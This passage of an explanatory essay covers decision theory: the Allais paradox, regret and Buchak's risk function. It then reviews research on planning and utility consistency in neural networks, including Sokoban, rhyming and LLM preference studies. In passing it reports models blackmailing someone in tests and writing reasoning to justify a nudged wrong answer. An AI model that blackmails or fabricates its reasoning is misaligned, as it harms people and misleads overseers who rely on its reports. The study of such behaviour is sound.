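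*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) gets round this by asking 900 people to state amounts instead of only choosing between gambles. For example, one can ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both, apart from random error. The paper reports no systematic difference between the paired answers.

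Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that errors can distort stated amounts too. They propose counting an effect only when more than half of the choices favour the certain prize in one question and more than half favour the riskier gamble in the other. This test finds no effect in the error-prone person above, because 75% and 56% are both above half. By the same test, 41% of the 143 designs still showed the common-ratio effect and 7% showed its reverse. In the 2024 experiments, the effect and its reverse each appeared 10% of the time.

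But a group's majority choice can switch between the two questions even when no individual's does. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer the certain prize. They choose it 90% of the time, but choose the corresponding gamble only 63% of the time in the second question, where the chances of winning are small. The other 30% strongly prefer the riskier gamble, and choose the safer option almost never in the first question and 16% of the time in the second. Across the group, 63% of choices favour the certain prize but only 49% favour the safer gamble in the second question, even though everyone is an expected-utility maximiser who makes errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that explanations of this general kind can account for almost any behaviour. In 10,000 simulations of someone following prospect theory, a test that allowed for such explanations rejected expected utility only three times,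 while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

Testing the same person repeatedly gives better evidence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. To separate preferences from errors, the researchers used response times, since people decide faster when one option is clearly better. They counted a student as preferring an option only if, for every possible time limit, the student had chosen it within that limit at least as often as the alternative. This settled almost 90% of the preferences without assuming anything about the exact form of the errors.

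In one set of common-ratio gambles, 61% of students preferred the riskier gamble when neither option was certain, but only 9% did when the safer one was certain. The other two common-ratio sets gave similar results. The Allais pattern was weaker and appeared in only two of three sets, at 52% against 37% and 53% against 34%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that, in other work, they have used response times to find cycles in people's preferences that errors can't explain.

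The effects are therefore real for some people and some gambles, but not for all. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both Allais's pattern and the common-ratio effect when the probabilities were close to those in the classic experiments. Across much of the range, they found the common-ratio effect together with a strong reversal of Allais's pattern. The leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, don't allow that combination.

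People also preferred mixtures of two options to either option alone, but under expected utility a mixture can't be better than both. For example, someone might prefer $27 for certain to a 90% chance of $35, but prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35 to either of them. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest that people weigh their chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) similarly explain Allais's pattern by a dislike of receiving nothing, and find little evidence that people value certainty for its own sake.

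### Mistakes people would correct

Savage first chose A and D in Allais's two questions, then changed his mind. He imagined the numbered tickets and reasoned that his choice would make no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, so he should consider only tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, the two questions are identical. He still wanted the certain prize, so he switched from D to C and wrote that "I have corrected an error". His reasoning required him to change one of his choices, but it could have been either one. Someone else might have kept D and switched from A to B.

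Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether others would do the same. They explained six axioms with pictures of coloured circles and asked people whether they wanted relevant choices made for them according to each one. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. They weren't just agreeing with everything, because they accepted only about 10% of the control rules, which were the opposite of the axioms, such as choosing C over A if you choose A over B and B over C.

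People then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers showed people that their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, people changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

These averages cover six axioms, and Allais's pattern violates only some of them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People were clearly more willing to correct violations of an axiom than of its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule that if you pick an option from three, you should also pick it when one of the others is missing. The result for that rule held up in a new experiment with 451 people. There was no such evidence for independence. Bayle and colleagues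 also report that people in experiments by Slovic and Tversky (1974) and Humphrey and Kruse (2024) continued to violate independence after reading Savage's argument.

People may find independence harder to grasp, as Bayle and colleagues suggest. Persuasion is another problem. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching".

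Other ways of detecting mistakes give conflicting answers. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people.

- Checking whether people had understood the gambles gave no reason to call the common-ratio effect a mistake.
- Asking people how confident they were suggested that the mistake was not showing the effect.
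- Comparing the gambles with similar-looking tasks that involved no risk, and so had an objectively best answer, suggested that the effect was a mistake, since it appeared in both.

Low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure they would win. In the tasks without risk, the effect was much weaker among people who had realised there was no risk. So there is good evidence that people regard some inconsistencies, particularly cycles, as mistakes, but not that this explains Allais's pattern.

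### Putting regret into the outcome

Perhaps the mistake lies in how we describe the outcomes. If you draw ticket 1, you get nothing whether you chose B or D. But if you chose B, you turned down a certain million and may regret it for years, whereas if you chose D, you would probably have got nothing anyway.

Suppose the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. D then has a higher expected utility than C (0.12 against 0.11), but B also has a higher expected utility than A (1.01 against 1). If getting nothing after turning down a certain million instead has a utility of −2, B's expected utility falls to 0.99, so choosing A and D maximises expected utility.

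This explanation predicts that people will stop choosing this way if they can't feel regret. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near the end of their life whose children will receive the money but will never be told about the draw. A person who still prefers A and D in this case can't be trying to avoid regret. We could instead add to the description of the outcome that the person took an avoidable risk, which is true whether or not anyone feels bad about it. But then it's hard to think of any choices we couldn't justify by adding something.

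According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Regret might count as such a difference, but the wording of the disease problem presumably doesn't, since the same people live and die in both versions. This gives the theory some content again, but only by relying on a separate judgement about which preferences are justified.

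In a textbook, Schwarz accepts that no behaviour on its own conflicts with the unrestricted theory, but argues that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only when combined with other assumptions. For example, if we assume, as we safely can, that players in a chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, their moves can conflict with the theory.

The textbook identifies another drawback, which is that describing outcomes more richly can rule out the usual method of measuring utilities. In its example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child directly, because a toss is fairer. We can describe her as maximising expected utility if "Abbie gets the treat by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother chose her". But to measure her utilities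 by von Neumann's method, we would have to offer her a lottery between choosing Abbie without using chance and choosing Ben without using chance. No such lottery is possible, because a lottery uses chance.

### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak instead accepts that Allais's choices conflict with expected utility and argues that they are reasonable. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she adds a function r to an agent's utilities and probabilities, to represent how much the agent cares about improving its chances. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this value is the gamble's ordinary expected utility.

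Suppose r(p) = p², which describes a cautious person, and the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Then

value of A = 1

value of B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901

value of C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

value of D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

and the person chooses A and D. For gains, this has the same mathematical form as the 1992 version of prospect theory, but Buchak's agent doesn't misjudge any probabilities. It knows that ticket 1 has a 1% chance and simply cares a lot about the worst that could happen. Its choices also don't depend on how anyone words the options.

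The main difficulty appears when choices come in stages. Suppose this person has chosen A, and then learns that the ticket is one of the first 11. If they can now swap their million for a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1, they will, because they value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the million at 1. If the ticket is one of the other 89, they get $1 million anyway. They have therefore ended up with gamble B, which they rejected at the start. If they had foreseen this, they would have paid to make the swap impossible.

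A defender can reply that the person should stick to the original plan. The person would then turn down a gamble they now prefer, because of tickets that can no longer come up, much as Thornley's agent turns down an option because of what it gave up earlier. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether a choice should take into account only what can still happen. Dividing the problem into stages also changes how real people choose, and the Allais pattern disappeared in Conlisk's three-step version.

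### Several valuations in one person

Buchak's agent still values gambles in one fixed way. The price reversals suggest that people may not, because they seem to value the same bet differently when choosing between bets than when pricing them.

Some neuroscientists have looked for separate valuation systems in the brain. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some brain areas responded more when one payment was immediate, while others responded to all the choices alike. They concluded that one system favours immediate rewards and another weighs rewards at any time. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in some of the same areas followed how much each person valued a payment, whether it was immediate or months away. This fits a single valuation that gives less weight to later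 rewards. There is stronger evidence that habits and plans both affect choices, but it depends on how well people understand the task.

Several systems could together produce cyclic preferences even if each was consistent, as with the company board that decides by majority vote. But Allais's choices don't require several systems, since a single system with Buchak's risk function would make them too. The same process may also give different answers when the question draws attention to different things, so a change in valuation doesn't have to come from a separate part of the brain.

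People may still be planning under any of these explanations. Someone facing Allais's first question can imagine drawing ticket 1, forecast how they would feel, compare this with the certain million and choose A because of the comparison. But the process reading also requires weighing outcomes according to expected utility. So if we don't add anything to the outcomes, a person who chooses A and D for these reasons is a planner but not an expected-utility maximiser.

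The thermostat passes the behavioural test without forecasting anything. It passes even if we count only how close the room stays to 20 degrees, because it has just two actions and always responds to a given temperature in the same way. Nobody can ask it to price a gamble, or describe the same outcome to it first as people saved and then as people lost. People can compare almost any two options, so they have far more opportunities to contradict themselves.

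## Planning and consistency in trained neural networks

Language models can compare almost any two options, so researchers can give them the kinds of tests that reveal inconsistent choices in people. Researchers can also record all the activity inside a neural network, change part of it and see whether the network behaves differently. Together, these methods let them test the same system for consistent choice and for planning.

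A neural network processes its input in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Researchers can test whether that activity contains a plan.

1. Run the network many times, recording its activity and what it does later.
2. Train a probe, which is a very simple classifier, to predict the later behaviour from the earlier activity.
3. Change the activity to the kind that goes with a different plan.
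4. See whether the network carries out the new plan.

A probe alone isn't enough to show planning, because it can find information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, but producing them doesn't require planning. Someone could also read forecasts from the disconnected predictor in Shah's twitching robot, but changing those forecasts wouldn't change how the robot twitches.

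### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure. Networks of this 2019 design play better when they get extra time before moving. This suggests that they plan, but learned rules of thumb might also explain the improvement.

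Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network's activity already contained much of this information.

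When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network kept computing, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once.

To test whether these plans controlled the player's moves, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the player then solved the puzzle by the long route.

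| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Extra computation improved the network's plans. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those rounds. They also tested versions of the network saved during training. The more accurately the probes could read a version's plans, the more additional puzzles it tended to solve when given extra computation.

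This is strong evidence on the process reading. The theorems about world models in policies don't show whether an agent uses the information its policy contains, but this network uses its predictions to choose moves. The evidence that it compares plans is weaker and comes mainly from individual examples, such as one in which the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked.

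The experiment doesn't show that the network maximises expected utility. Sokoban involves no chance, so a planner that ranked plans by their worst outcome would make the same moves. The researchers also altered the plan directly, not the value of any outcome, so we don't know whether the network would make a new plan if its goal changed. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but we don't yet know whether networks learn to plan in general.

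### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it had written any of the second line, its activity at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

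When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity on 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence comes from a few examples and from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For example, they took a model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added the difference to the model's activity while it was completing a couplet whose first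 line rhymed with "sick". Most models then rhymed with "pain" about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme.

To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. One such line begins "And stood for years, enduring every" and originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". Even without the first line, every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

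Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. In their simplest test, models completed "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Of the Qwen-3 models they tested, those with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion usually wrote "an" correctly. Switching off the activity that represented "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

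Hanna and Ameisen could change a couplet's rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the lines, which may have hidden any help from the preceding words. This could explain why their result disagrees with that of Maar and colleagues.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so those two models weren't using the rhyme information at the line break. They relied instead on activity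 at the last word of the first line.

These experiments are also relevant to the process reading, but they are further from expected utility than the Sokoban result. A model that chooses "rabbit" in advance and writes towards it has a representation of its own future text that guides what it writes now. If "rabbit" and "habit" are competing candidates, the model may even be comparing options in a small way. But none of the experiments tested whether the model ranks the outcomes each option would lead to.

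Signs of planning generally increased with model size in all three 2026 studies, but none of the studies tested the strongest models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning, because when a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. Models trained on the results of their own output must continue from their mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

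Models can also plan in writing, by listing options and working out where each would lead. If the written comparison determines what the model does, it is planning, and we can read the plan without a probe. But sometimes the model reaches its answer before it writes the reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it.

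### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

A forum post from March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, argues that language models can be very capable with little or no internal planning. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would pursue their goals ruthlessly, but the models of early 2026 didn't seem to.

The proposed explanation is that a model is an enormous collection of short calculations, or circuits. They are short because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the calculation behind each token. Training stores the circuits, and the model uses whichever ones suit the text so far. If so, most of the optimising may have happened during training. This would fit Garrabrant's conjecture, which allows the agent-like architecture to be in a program's history instead of the program itself.

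The author's evidence is informal. On hard problems, models often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often seem to use the details of a failed attempt to work out a better one. When they misbehave in tests, for example by blackmailing someone, the misbehaviour looks like another strategy they are trying rather than part of a larger plan.

Part of the argument is that a token carries only about ten bits of information, which seems too little to pass a complicated plan from one calculation to the next. Commenters replied that later calculations can also read much of the internal activity behind earlier tokens. For example, Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3-27B, five small components carry most of the information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break, where it influences words several tokens later. This information doesn't have to pass through the text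 in between.

Another commenter pointed out that any program can be built from simple enough parts. A chess computer can plan even though it consists of logic gates, none of which can plan alone. So even if every circuit is shallow, the model as a whole may still plan. The author accepts that long written reasoning allows much longer calculations, which might make the whole argument irrelevant, and puts 55% on "LLMs are agents" and 45% on "LLMs are stochastic parrots".

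*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) instead defends the behavioural claim that a model can do tasks that are similar enough to ones in its training data, and no others. One test is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. If the theory is right, the alterations should hurt LLMs more than people. But a planner with a wrong model of the rules would also play chmess badly, so failing at it wouldn't show that an LLM doesn't plan. The theory is also hard to test unless someone specifies in advance how similar the tasks must be.

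### Fitting a utility function to a language model

A network can plan without having stable preferences, so consistency has to be tested separately. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

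They then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. Because answers vary, they gave each outcome x an average utility μx and a variance σx², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The fitted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. A model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it usually chose the third over the first, no utilities would fit all three results.

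The fit was better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on gambles, such as equal chances of $100 and nothing. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The same was true when a model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the next presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the chance the model gives each one.

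These results are relevant to the behavioural reading. The researchers chose the outcomes in advance, so the models could have failed the test, and the weaker ones often did. But the results aren't evidence of planning, because a lookup table with an entry for each of the 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes could give the same answers as any of the models.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to read the utilities from the models' internal activity. In the larger models, the probes predicted the models' choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, which shows that the activity contains information about the utilities. As with the rhymes at the line break, researchers would have to change the activity to find out whether the models use that information to choose.

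### Order, wording and risk

Critics questioned what the forced choices measure. One reader found that GPT-4o-mini's choice between saving a life and getting $30 depended on which option came first. The reader also suggested that a model might read the question as being about which piece of news would be more welcome. On that reading, it could choose the $30 because the money is unexpected, while people recover from serious illnesses every day.

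If a network always chooses the second option, averaging its choices over both orders of the options gives a 50% preference for each, which the fitted model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person who doesn't mind which option they get might also always pick A. That is reasonable when the two options are about equally good. It is less convincing when they are a life and $30, because a habit of choosing by position is then treated as valuing the two equally.

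*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives the defence some support. In the study, models chose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. Their choices largely passed the study's tests of the utility axioms, and the position bias appeared when the options were nearly identical. But adding a third portfolio could change a model's relative preference between the first two, which the study's utility model doesn't allow.

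Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. By contrast, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that innocuous changes to a question can strengthen or weaken biases, such as favouring an option for its position or its place in the alphabet, usually for no obvious reason. Both findings could be right, because a ranking of very different outcomes may be stable overall even if such changes easily reverse close comparisons.

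A model's implied preferences can also depend on how much it reasons before answering. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika said, in a comment quoted in a discussion of *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, that such ratios come much closer to one to one when models can reason first. A utility function fitted to one-letter answers may therefore not describe the choices the same model makes after reasoning.

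Reasoning also seems to help with risky choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. According to the summary in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the models often violated the axioms, but those that reasoned longer violated them far less. *Revealed Rationality* also describes researchers who exploited trained language models with Dutch books and money pumps.

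Language models also show another kind of inconsistency when asked for numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The answers broke this rule so badly that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The estimates concern someone else's preferences, but they resemble the human price reversals because the valuation depends on how one asks for it.

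### Preferences and effort

A utility function that fits a model's answers to one kind of question well may not predict what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence for the predictive reading, although answering such a question is much like stating a preference.

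Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the utilities predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

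| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Told to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 77% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance. A maximiser with no reason to save effort could produce this result, because many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a country that the model ranked low. It should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing, so the two entries should be equally good. But Zhou and Ackerman also report that models wrote no better for a highly ranked outcome than for no outcome at all, even though telling them to try harder improved their work. The models didn't simply ignore the consequences, since harmful outcomes made their writing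 worse.

This counts against the predictive reading of these utilities, at least for predicting how well models perform tasks. The utilities may better predict behaviour that resembles choosing. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.
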